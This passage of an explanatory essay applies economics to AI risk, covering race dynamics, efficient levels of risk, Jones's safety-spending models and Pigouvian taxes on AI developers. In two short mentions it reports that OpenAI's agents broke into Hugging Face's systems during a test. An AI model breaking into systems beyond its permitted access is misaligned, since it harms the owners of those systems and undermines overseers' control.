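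In the model, promises to be careful can also help, as long as rivals believe them. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if one firm convincingly commits to a slower pace, the others should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect. But an unsupported promise is hard to believe, because a firm gains by persuading its rivals to slow down while it speeds up.

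Competition does not make every kind of safety worse. Anthropic hopes to encourage a "race to the top" in which developers compete to be the safest. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition reduces the faults customers notice but doubts that it will reliably reduce the others.

### When the same disaster hits every competitor

It might seem that a large enough danger would stop the race by itself, since the winner of a fatal race dies too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two countries are racing to deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains a prize *V*. Otherwise each country loses *D*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the countries' expected gains are:

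Leader: π*V* – (1 – π)*D* – *I*

Follower: –(1 – π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better by π*V* – *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion, the investment costs $100 billion, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each country $20 trillion. The leader expects to lose $1.2 trillion and the follower $2 trillion, so each country would rather lead. If the disaster cost each country $200 trillion, the leader would expect to lose $19.2 trillion and the follower $20 trillion, so leading would still be better by $0.8 trillion.

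Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes over which countries deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. In the $20 trillion example, it covers prizes worth between about $111 billion and $2.3 trillion. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until the prize was worth about $4.6 trillion. A worse disaster raises the upper end of the region but not the lower end, so the region widens.

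This result depends on what a country expects its rival to do if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. But if neither country deploys, neither suffers the disaster. Suppose that waiting in the $20 trillion example gives a 50% chance that the rival waits too, in which case nobody gains or loses anything. Waiting then costs an expected $1 trillion, less than the $1.2 trillion loss from leading. If the disaster would cost $200 trillion, a 5% chance that the rival waits is enough to make waiting the better choice. So a greater danger does discourage racing if one country's restraint has some chance of producing restraint by the other.

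Other researchers are more hopeful than Tan about restraint. In a model from the research organisation RAND, countries deciding whether to accelerate weigh the advantage of going first against the risks. As Tan summarises it, restraint becomes stable once the risks outweigh that advantage, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Tan says the results differ because the RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's own model describes a race already under way. Leaders who believe that nothing could slow their rival will act as Tan predicts, even if that belief is wrong.

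A country may also believe that its own system would be safer than its rival's. If it expects a 95% chance of a safe result when it leads and a 90% chance when its rival does, leading cuts the expected cost of a $20 trillion disaster by $1 trillion, which doubles the apparent value of the prize. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones describing the same reasoning among AI companies, each of which thinks it may be safer than the others and so should stay in the race. At least one of two rivals must be wrong if each believes it is safer than the other.

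Tan suggests reducing the prize for leading through a windfall clause, an agreement that the winner will share its gains. In the $20 trillion example, the follower would have to receive about 49% of the prize before the leader waited as long as the planner would. Inspection helps while both countries are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time. It may do harm when they are close to it, because a country that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

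### States have no one to enforce the rules

A government can move its own developers out of a prisoner's dilemma by fining those that skip tests. No comparable authority can fine the United States or China, so an agreement between them will last only if each country finds it in its own interest to comply. A government may also fear that requiring tests will make its developers lose their lead over foreign competitors.

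American officials often use this fear as an argument against regulation. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They object that the race has no finish line, since a country could keep a lasting military lead only by permanently disabling its rival. Talk of a race may also help to create one, because each country reads the other's investment as a threat and responds with more of its own. In *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*, the economist is pessimistic about stopping this arms race, which he says neither country is willing to slow.

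Others think that self-interest could lead countries to agree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that it could lead them towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that seeking cooperation serves each country better than racing. These arguments are strongest if leaders believe both that the danger is large and that the other side might hold back, as the example with a 50% chance of restraint suggests.

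*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reviews proposals ranging from a worldwide moratorium to an international monopoly on advanced AI research. The monopoly resembles American plans of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected, and it faces some of the same obstacles. More modest steps include bringing Chinese experts into existing safety forums. Safety research can help even without an agreement, because a country that publishes its methods also makes its rival's systems safer. In Tan's model, each country has a selfish reason to publish, because it suffers from the other's accidents.

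### Attempts to slow down together

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Choi and colleagues count 33,707 signatures by September 2024. The letter addressed every laboratory at once, as the prisoner's dilemma requires, but it offered no way to check who had paused and no penalty for carrying on. Developers went on to train much more powerful models.

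The attempts of 2026 have the same weakness. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slower pace in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", but an essay cannot bind his rivals. The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, so a company that skips a test because it expects to earn 7 risks little more than its reputation. The dialogue between the United States and China may help each side learn what the other is doing. That could be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side would still do better by racing.

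Voluntary promises work better if outsiders can check them. If every laboratory agreed to admit the same inspectors, each developer would know whether its rivals were testing, even if the inspectors had no power to punish anyone. Breaking a promise would also do more damage to a developer's reputation. Inspectors would have to share what they found about safety without revealing how close each developer was to its next release, since that information could speed up a tight race.

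Antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree among themselves to delay new models. American law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices or output, and a joint delay resembles a limit on output. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

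There is good reason for this strictness, since companies that agree to delay a product for safety can use the same meetings to protect their profits. Suppose two developers agree on a delay that prevents $1 billion of expected harm but costs their customers $3 billion. They might present it as a safety measure even though it leaves the public $2 billion worse off. Courts cannot easily tell such an agreement from a useful one, particularly when the companies supply most of the evidence about the danger.

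Agreements between developers on how to test AI systems carry less legal risk than agreements on when to release them. Askell and colleagues stress that developers can cooperate on safety while still competing on research. A government can also delay releases itself, after hearing from the companies, customers and critics, so that developers need no private agreement. The conflict between antitrust policy and safety is harder to avoid over mergers, because antitrust authorities usually want more competitors, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that having fewer is sometimes safer.

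### Is there a trap at all?

Developers may be racing because they think it is a good idea. If they judge the danger to be small or the benefits to be enormous, they would release quickly even without rivals. Suppose two such developers expect to earn 6 each if neither tests, instead of the 2 shown in the first table. Testing together would earn them only 5 each, so an agreement to test would leave both worse off by their own estimates. They therefore don't face a dilemma that an agreement could solve.

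There are reasonable arguments for speed. *AI acceleration* argues that if reaching safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 leaves less time for something to go wrong. Faster growth would also make societies richer, and richer societies spend more on safety. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year, the total risk is about 18% over 20 years but about 5% over five. However, this comparison assumes that hurrying does not make each year more dangerous. If hurrying raised the annual risk above about 4%, the faster route would be more dangerous.

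Some evidence suggests that developers don't consider the danger negligible. Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement, which Tan quotes, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But a developer could take the risk seriously and still think it worth taking, even without competitors.

Developers' public calls for regulation are also ambiguous. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may want common rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A large company that hoped the rules would burden smaller rivals would want them too. An offer to slow down if others do is also weak evidence of intent, because a developer that planned to cheat would have good reason to make the same offer.

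How developers respond to changes in competitive pressure would be better evidence of whether competition forces them to take risks. A developer trapped by competition should test for longer when it has a comfortable lead, and should slow down when inspectors confirm that its rivals have slowed down. A developer that simply thinks the risk is worth taking should do neither. Records of internal decisions would also help if they showed whether managers shortened a test because of a rival's release date or because they thought the test was unnecessary.

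The two explanations can both be true of different companies, or of different people in the same company. The original external cost remains under either explanation, but the remedies differ. Trapped developers should welcome a binding rule that applies to all of them, while confident developers will resist it unless someone changes their minds about the danger or makes them pay for it.

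## How much AI risk is efficient, and why the answer is rarely zero

Whether a government sets rules for developers or charges them for the risk they create, it has to decide how much precaution is enough. The usual economic answer is to add precautions until the next dollar spent prevents only a dollar of expected harm. Further precautions would cost more than the harm they prevent. Some risk normally remains at that point, and economists call it the efficient level of risk.

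### The next dollar of precaution

In the testing example, one round of testing cost $1 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. Suppose a second round would cost $3 billion more, because the remaining flaws are harder to find, and would cut the chance to 0.1%.

| Rounds of testing | Chance of disaster | Total cost of testing | Expected harm | Testing plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
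| None | 1% | $0 | $10bn | $10bn |
| One | 0.2% | $1bn | $2bn | $3bn |
| Two | 0.1% | $4bn | $1bn | $5bn |

The first round prevents $8 billion of expected harm for $1 billion. The second would cost $3 billion and prevent only another $1 billion of expected harm, so the developer should stop after one round and accept the remaining 0.2% risk. The only sure way to remove that risk is not to release the system, which would give up $10 billion of benefits to prevent $2 billion of expected harm.

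Many precautions come in smaller steps. In Shavell's notation, where *x* is spending on care and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident that does damage *L*, the efficient amount of care satisfies:

–*p*′(*x*)*L* = 1

The left side is the expected harm that one more dollar prevents. It usually falls as spending rises, because a sensible developer starts with the precautions that prevent the most harm per dollar. But a monitoring system might prevent no harm when it is half built, after $2 billion of spending, and $8 billion of harm when it is finished, after $4 billion. Someone who considered only what the first few dollars prevent would never start it, so it is safer to compare totals, as the table does.

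The efficient level of risk also depends on how much damage a disaster would do. If it would do $5 trillion of damage, the second round would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, which is more than its $3 billion cost.

### What a small chance of death is worth

Many of the worst AI disasters would kill people, so the calculation needs a dollar value for deaths. Economists derive one from what people will pay for slightly more safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That amount is the value of a statistical life, but it doesn't mean that any of these people would agree to die for that sum.

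American government agencies value each life saved at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million a life, which makes them a bargain. By the same measure, the second round of testing is a poor use of money. Its $3 billion would save 2,500 lives if spent on something as cost-effective as airbags, while the $1 billion of harm the testing prevents is equivalent to 100 lives.

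The value of a statistical life makes even a small risk of extinction very expensive. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

### Jones's model of safety spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, built a model around that calculation. He started from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in a pandemic with a death rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones concedes that 4% was not necessarily the right amount. Platypus Economics notes that he wrote this paper and an earlier one on AI risk before he took leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic.

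In the model, a typical person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of the period, humanity dies out with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If it survives, the person enjoys the rest of a life worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

*u*(*c*) + [1 – δ(*x*)]β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction that consumption brings, and β reduces the weight of the future slightly. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition:

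*u*′(*c*) = –δ′(*x*)β*V*

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in the chance of extinction that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. This is the same marginal rule, with the cost of safety measured in lost consumption. Jones rearranges it to give the share of income, *s*, that should go on safety:

*s*/(1 – *s*) = η × δ × (value of remaining life ÷ consumption)

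The first term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it plausible that η is at least 0.01. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 times annual consumption, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

His full calculation assumes a 1% chance of extinction within ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would halve the removable part, and spending another year's GDP would halve it again. With no weight given to future generations, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

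| Assumptions | Spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Nobody knows the right assumptions, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen ones, including starting risks anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

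The zeros come from simulations in which the risk is low, spending does little to reduce it, or both. There, even the first dollar of safety spending buys less than a dollar's worth of survival. Starting from the baseline, the best budget falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective. People in these simulations still face the risk, but paying to reduce it would leave them worse off.

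The 8.1% average is not a recommended budget either, because someone who doesn't know which simulation describes the world has to choose one budget for all of them. They could also gain a lot from first finding out whether safety work is effective.

### Does the baseline add up?

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year looks too high by the paper's own figures. Jones calculates that people would give up about 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

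The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The model's period lasts ten years, so a life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 periods of it, but the calculation uses a figure based on 180. If the calculation counts all ten years of lost consumption, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of survival, so the best budget is zero. The corrected best budget is 15.8% for a starting risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a starting risk of 5%. This correction would also lower the 8.1% average and raise the share of simulations in which the best budget is zero.

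This weakens the specific estimates more than the general argument. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though not necessarily within ten years. Anyone who accepts those figures still has reason to spend heavily on reducing the risk.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to business lobbyists, said that a smaller budget of $100 billion a year was easy to justify. Over ten years that comes to $1 trillion. The lives of about 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, are worth $3,400 trillion. The spending is therefore worth its cost if it cuts the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%.

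Jones's baseline implies that the first $1 trillion would cut the risk by only about 0.011 percentage points, so the spending would fail a cost-benefit test that counted only American lives. But extinction would also kill the other 7.7 billion people, and if Americans valued those lives at even $1 million each, a cut of 0.009 points would justify the spending. The right budget depends mainly on how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, which nobody has measured, and on whether the country that pays counts foreign lives.

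Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend on AI safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That is probably true, since known safety funding is a tiny fraction of $100 billion a year, but the model alone cannot prove it.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They estimate that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if it is as unlikely as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. That is the value of complete safety, so it is a sensible budget only if the money can buy complete safety.

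### How much risk would justify building AI at all?

The spending model assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI. Jones had earlier asked whether anyone should, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). In one version of his model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone as soon as it is switched on. Jones calculated the largest chance worth taking.

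The efficient amount of AI risk depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines as people get richer. Economists measure the speed of this decline with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, known as logarithmic utility, every 10% rise in consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, however rich people already are. Economists more often assume that γ is above 1, which means that satisfaction levels off. When γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much satisfaction as the one before.

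| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones's 2025 talk summarised the cutoff as 2% or less for a γ of 2 or 3, but in this model that is true only when γ is 3.

The second column shows why even unlimited wealth does not justify much risk. When γ is 2, an average American's satisfaction is 6 on a scale where infinite consumption gives 7. If the alternative were no growth, the highest risk of death worth accepting would be 1 in 7. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide about half of the gain from infinite consumption, after allowing for the delay, so the cutoff falls to 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

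This ceiling does not apply to longer lives. If AI halved the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 years to 200. People would then be trading one risk of death against another, and even the most cautious would accept about a 1 in 4 chance of extinction. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth. Medical advances would justify the extra risk only if a safer system could not deliver most of them.

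People disagree about γ, and Jones points out that their circumstances matter too. Someone very poor has more to gain from growth and might take a gamble that a rich person would refuse. He also suggests that entrepreneurs may be unusually tolerant of risk. A founder with logarithmic preferences could sincerely judge a 1 in 3 chance of extinction worth taking, and would then impose it on billions of people who would accept no more than 1 in 20.

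Growiec and Prettner are much stricter than Jones. Assuming moderate risk aversion and growth of 30% a year, they would develop the technology only if the immediate chance of extinction were below 0.28%. The cutoffs range from 0.28% to 93.4%, so none is reliable enough to serve as a legal limit.

### Is it better to wait?

Besides developing AI now or never, society can develop it later. Waiting is most valuable when adoption would be hard to undo. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that can be adopted one sector at a time and might be able to cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it.

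Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. In one numerical example, people start by thinking there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. By adopting the technology slowly, society gets some of its benefits while leaving most sectors free to avoid it if it proves dangerous. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

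If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of it. The result depends on damage growing in step with capability. If harms are small compared with benefits, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

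Private companies in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they count only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with a dangerous sector among the first. For example, AI disinformation could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve matters by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones.

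One argument for delaying AI adoption assumes that evidence of harm arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that adopting AI sooner can be better when harms come to light only through use.

Suppose a system would produce $10 billion of benefits a year for two years, but has a 35% chance of also doing $30 billion of damage a year. Using it everywhere in the first year would reveal any harm, while using it in half the economy would have a 50% chance of revealing it. If no harm appears in a trial, everyone uses the system in the second year.

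| Use in the first year | Expected gain if people can stop using it | Expected gain if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Half | $2.75bn | $1bn |
| Full | $6bn | –$1bn |

Full use is expected to lose $0.5 billion in the first year. If people can stop using the system, that loss is worth accepting, because there is a 65% chance of learning that the system is safe and gaining $10 billion in the second year. If they cannot stop, a trial in half the economy is better, because it provides some of the information while limiting the damage.

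Each model fits some AI risks. Gans has the better argument for harms such as those chatbots might cause in schools. Nobody can learn in a laboratory how chatbots will change schools over ten years, and a school can stop using one, though perhaps not easily. But learning through use doesn't help with a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Laboratory tests can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during one.

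The value of a pause therefore depends on how much safer it makes the next system. A forum post that extends Jones's model, *'The AI Dilemma'*, considers a six-month pause that would cut the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of its cases, the loss from delay outweighs the benefit of the added safety. The pause is worthwhile only if people keep getting substantial satisfaction from extra wealth and either it cuts the risk to 0.9% or the future counts for nearly as much as the present.

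### Losses that nobody can average out

Expected harm is a natural way to price ammonia leaks because a fund can collect from a thousand plants and pay for the one that leaks, but no fund can do this for extinction. A 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people and the certain death of 8 million cause the same expected number of deaths, but many people think the first is worse because it could also end humanity's future. Jones's earlier paper treats such cases alike, and he acknowledges that people who see them differently might want stricter limits.

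One reply is to add the value of civilisation's future to the damage, *L*, and apply the same rule. This is logically sound, but nobody buys or sells small chances of saving civilisation, so there is no market evidence for that value.

A more practical problem is that risk accumulates over repeated releases. If developers make 50 releases, each with a 0.2% chance of disaster that looks efficient on its own, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%. Society can absorb a $1 trillion loss, but if the disaster is extinction, each release also puts the benefits of all the others at risk. A regulator who judges releases one at a time may leave that out.

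Expected harm may be infinite. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, a 0.01% chance of a $100 trillion disaster, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $10 billion to expected harm, so the total has no limit. If each disaster were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the total would be only about $11 billion. Statisticians say the first distribution has a fatter tail.

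Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that catastrophes tend to have fat tails because people learn very little from experience about events far outside it. He put the chance of global warming eventually exceeding 10°C at about 5%, and of it exceeding 20°C at about 1%, but called these figures "wildly uncertain". In his model, such uncertainty can make the expected benefit of saving another dollar for the future infinite. As Nordhaus (2010) summarised it, standard cost-benefit analysis cannot then be applied.

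An infinite expected loss doesn't help in choosing between precautions, because it would justify unlimited spending on any of them, including those against asteroids and pandemics, and perhaps on developing AI to prevent such disasters. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but found that Weitzman's result holds only under limited conditions.

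Weitzman made the loss finite by putting a very large value on civilisation, much like the value of a statistical life. Valuing everyone now alive at the American figure of $10 million each gives a total of $80,000 trillion. A 1 in a million chance of extinction then has an expected cost of $80 billion, and a 1 in 10 million chance $8 billion. These answers are finite, but they depend heavily on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Weitzman's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust any precise figure for the efficient level of AI risk, but not a reason to demand zero risk.

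### People who bear the risk without a say

After one round of testing in the main example, outsiders still bear $2 billion of expected harm. The developer and its users gain enough to compensate them and still come out ahead, but the standard test of efficiency does not require compensation. The people who may die include, for example, a farmer who, unlike the users, never chose to use the system.

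Defenders of the efficient level reply that a society that required everyone's consent to risk would have no cars, aeroplanes or power stations. Drivers impose small risks on one another, and most people are better off with roads than without. The argument is weaker when the gains go mainly to a few companies and their customers. Paying people for the risk in advance would be fairer, but it would not amount to consent, since nobody could refuse the payment and avoid the risk. Requiring unanimous consent would let any one person block AI, just as the last household to sign could block a factory in the discussion of Coase. Democratic approval is a reasonable substitute within one country, but American voters cannot consent on behalf of the farmer if he lives in Kenya.

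People not yet born can't vote, and economists usually discount the future. At 3% a year, a life lost a century from now counts for about a twentieth of one lost today. In Jones's table, counting just one future generation raises his baseline budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Greater concern for the future does not always favour caution. Suppose the same number of people are born each year, and AI would let them live twice as long. The population would eventually double. Someone who cares only about total well-being and does not discount the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve this. When Jones combined very low discounting with a halved death rate and infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk rose above 90%. Most people would take this as a sign that something is wrong with adding up well-being in this way, rather than as a reason to accept such risks.

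The value of a statistical life is also hard to apply to large risks. A person who pays $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death might not accept $5 million to face a 1 in 2 chance, and many people would refuse any sum. But few people could pay $5 million to avoid such a risk, so their willingness to pay understates how much they want to live. Jones's model partly allows for this, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. A simple approximation that ignores this effect, among others, gives a baseline budget of 40% of GDP instead of 15.8%.

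What people can pay for safety also depends on what they earn. If regulators valued each life by what local people can pay, a disaster in a poor country would count as a smaller loss than one that killed the same number of people in a rich country. Using the same value for everyone avoids this, but that choice is ethical rather than economic. A government could also limit the risk that anyone may impose on others without their agreement, and apply cost-benefit analysis only to risks below that limit.

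### When the efficient choice is not to release

In the main example, the system produces $10 billion of benefits. If no one can do more than two rounds of testing, the efficient choice depends on how bad the disaster would be.

| Damage if disaster strikes | Best choice | Remaining chance of disaster | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1tn | Test once, then release | 0.2% | $7bn |
| $4tn | Test twice, then release | 0.1% | $2bn |
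| $8tn | Do not release | 0% | $0 |

If a disaster would do more than $6 trillion of harm, even two rounds of testing leave more expected harm than the release is worth. The efficient level of risk is then zero, under the same marginal rule. Extinction is far above that threshold. If it would cost $80,000 trillion, a system with $196 billion of benefits after testing costs would be worth releasing only if its chance of killing everyone were less than about 1 in 400,000. The cutoffs of 2% or more in Jones's earlier paper apply to a technology that makes everyone much richer permanently, not to a single new chatbot.

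Jones's earlier paper also includes a simpler model in which the danger continues for as long as people run the AI. He values a year of an average American's life at six times their annual consumption, so an AI that raises growth to 10% a year is not worth switching on if the annual chance of extinction is more than about 1.7%. Someone with logarithmic preferences would run the AI for 40 years at a 1% annual risk, accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction over that period, but would not run it at all at 2%. Estimates of AI risk differ by much more than one percentage point, so two people with identical values could reasonably disagree about whether to run it.

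Some uses of AI are not worth allowing even when the possible damage is small. A service for making fake nude pictures of classmates does more harm than good even with only one customer. It resembles commercial fraud, which Pigou thought only prohibition could remedy.

A decision not to release can be temporary. Suppose that in the $8 trillion case another year of research would cost $2 billion and cut the remaining chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.02%. The total cost would be $7.6 billion, including two rounds of testing, the research and the remaining $1.6 billion of expected harm. The release would be worth $2.4 billion more than it cost, so waiting for the research would be efficient if the delay itself cost less than that.

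## Taxing AI risk: what to tax, at what rate, and when a tax fails

In the main example, testing once and then releasing is worth $7 billion to society, but a developer that ignores outside harm earns $1 billion more by skipping the test. A government could order the test, or it could follow Pigou and charge the developer for the risk, then let the developer decide how much to test and whether to release.

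### A tax equal to expected harm

Suppose the developer must pay a tax on release equal to the expected harm to outsiders.

| | Earnings | Cost of testing | Tax | Developer's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | $4bn | $0 | $10bn | –$6bn | $0 |
| One round | $4bn | $1bn | $2bn | $1bn | $7bn |
| Two rounds | $4bn | $4bn | $1bn | –$1bn | $5bn |
| No release | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

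The developer tests once and releases, which is also the best choice for society. The government has to estimate the expected harm, but it doesn't need to know what testing costs.

In Shavell's notation, a developer that earns *R* and spends *x* on care now chooses *x* to maximise:

*R* – *x* – *p*(*x*)*L*

The best choice satisfies –*p*′(*x*)*L* = 1, which is the condition for the efficient amount of care. Adding a fixed sum to the tax would not change this condition, because the developer would owe that sum no matter how careful it was. The $8 billion difference between the two bills gives the developer its incentive to test, while the level of the bills determines whether it releases anything.

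The tax should leave out any harm the developer already expects to pay for. If victims could collect $50 billion from the developer in court, releasing a model untested would already cost the developer an expected $0.5 billion, so the right tax would be $9.5 billion instead of $10 billion.

The tax rate doesn't have to be exact in this example. The developer tests once and then releases the system if the rate is anywhere between an eighth of the expected harm and one and a half times that harm. At lower rates, testing costs more than it saves in tax, and at higher rates, even the tested system loses money. That is a twelvefold range, but estimates of AI risk vary by more than that.

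A tax of this kind also reduces the judgment-proof problem. Few companies could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, but this developer can pay $2 billion in advance out of its earnings. The tax loses this advantage when the risk is extinction. If the loss is $80,000 trillion, the tax on a 0.2% risk is $160 trillion, which no developer could pay, so the tax would effectively be a ban.

### When the tax stops a good release

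Now suppose the system earns the developer $2 billion instead of $4 billion, while users still gain $6 billion beyond what they pay. After paying for one round of testing and $2 billion in tax, the developer would lose $1 billion. It therefore does not release the system, even though society would have gained $5 billion from the release.

This happens because the tax makes the developer pay for all the harm to outsiders, but the developer cannot charge users for all the benefit they receive. Glazer (1997), in *Inducing investments and regulating externalities by command versus taxes*, points out that a tax at a constant rate may also not lead to the best outcome because a monopolist's gain from improving a product may differ from society's.

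A subsidy for the external benefits to users would fix this, and so would a lower tax. At a quarter of expected harm, the tax is $2.5 billion for the untested system and $0.5 billion for the tested one, and the developer gains $0.5 billion by testing once and releasing. But the lower rate also lets through systems that are not worth having. If users gained nothing beyond what they paid, the same release would leave society $1 billion worse off, but the developer would still gain $0.5 billion. A regulator therefore has to know something about a system's benefits as well as its risks.

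### What to tax

Governments usually tax things they can measure, such as electricity, sales and profits, but they can't directly measure the chance of a disaster. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the choice of what to tax should depend on the purpose of the tax, which may be to correct harmful behaviour, to redistribute AI's gains and costs, or to pay for regulators. A profits tax can serve the last two purposes without tracking harm, but a corrective tax has to fall on something that is close to the harm and that the company can still reduce.

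Suppose four taxes would each collect $2 billion from the developer if it tested once. One of them is on tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text.

| What the government taxes | Bill without testing | Bill after one round | What the bill tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Just under $2bn | $2bn | Roughly how capable the system is |
| Tokens | $2bn | $2bn | How much people use it |
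| Revenue | $2bn | $2bn | What customers pay |
| Assessed risk | $10bn | $2bn | The chance and size of a disaster |

Only the tax on assessed risk gives the developer a reason to test. Under each of the other taxes, the developer gains about $2 billion by releasing without testing and $1 billion by testing first, so it skips the test. Raising a flat tax above $4 billion would stop the release altogether, but no flat rate would make the developer test before releasing. A compute tax also makes testing slightly more expensive, because tests use computing power.

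Computing power is still a better guide to danger than revenue. Models trained with more of it are usually more capable, so they could do more damage if something went wrong. A government could tax compute and give a discount for passing safety tests. With a $10 billion charge and an 80% discount, the developer would owe $2 billion if its model passed and $10 billion if it didn't, the same as under the tax on assessed risk. Faivre and Cen discuss exemptions of this kind and warn that companies may satisfy the formal test while doing little to reduce the danger.

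Suppose the developer could spend $0.5 billion on making its system look safe without making it any safer. This would cost less than a real test and save the same $8 billion in tax. If auditors who caught the deception made the developer pay the missing $8 billion, they would need to catch it only slightly more than one time in 16 to make real testing cheaper. But they would have to catch it before a disaster, and they would have to discover what the developer had hidden about the model.

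It also matters which activity is taxed. Faivre and Cen prefer to tax use when harm grows with use, and to tax development when the existence of a dangerous model is the problem. A tax on tokens sold to customers would not have applied to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was using it internally. Similarly, a large developer can avoid a tax on bought computing power by building its own data centres.

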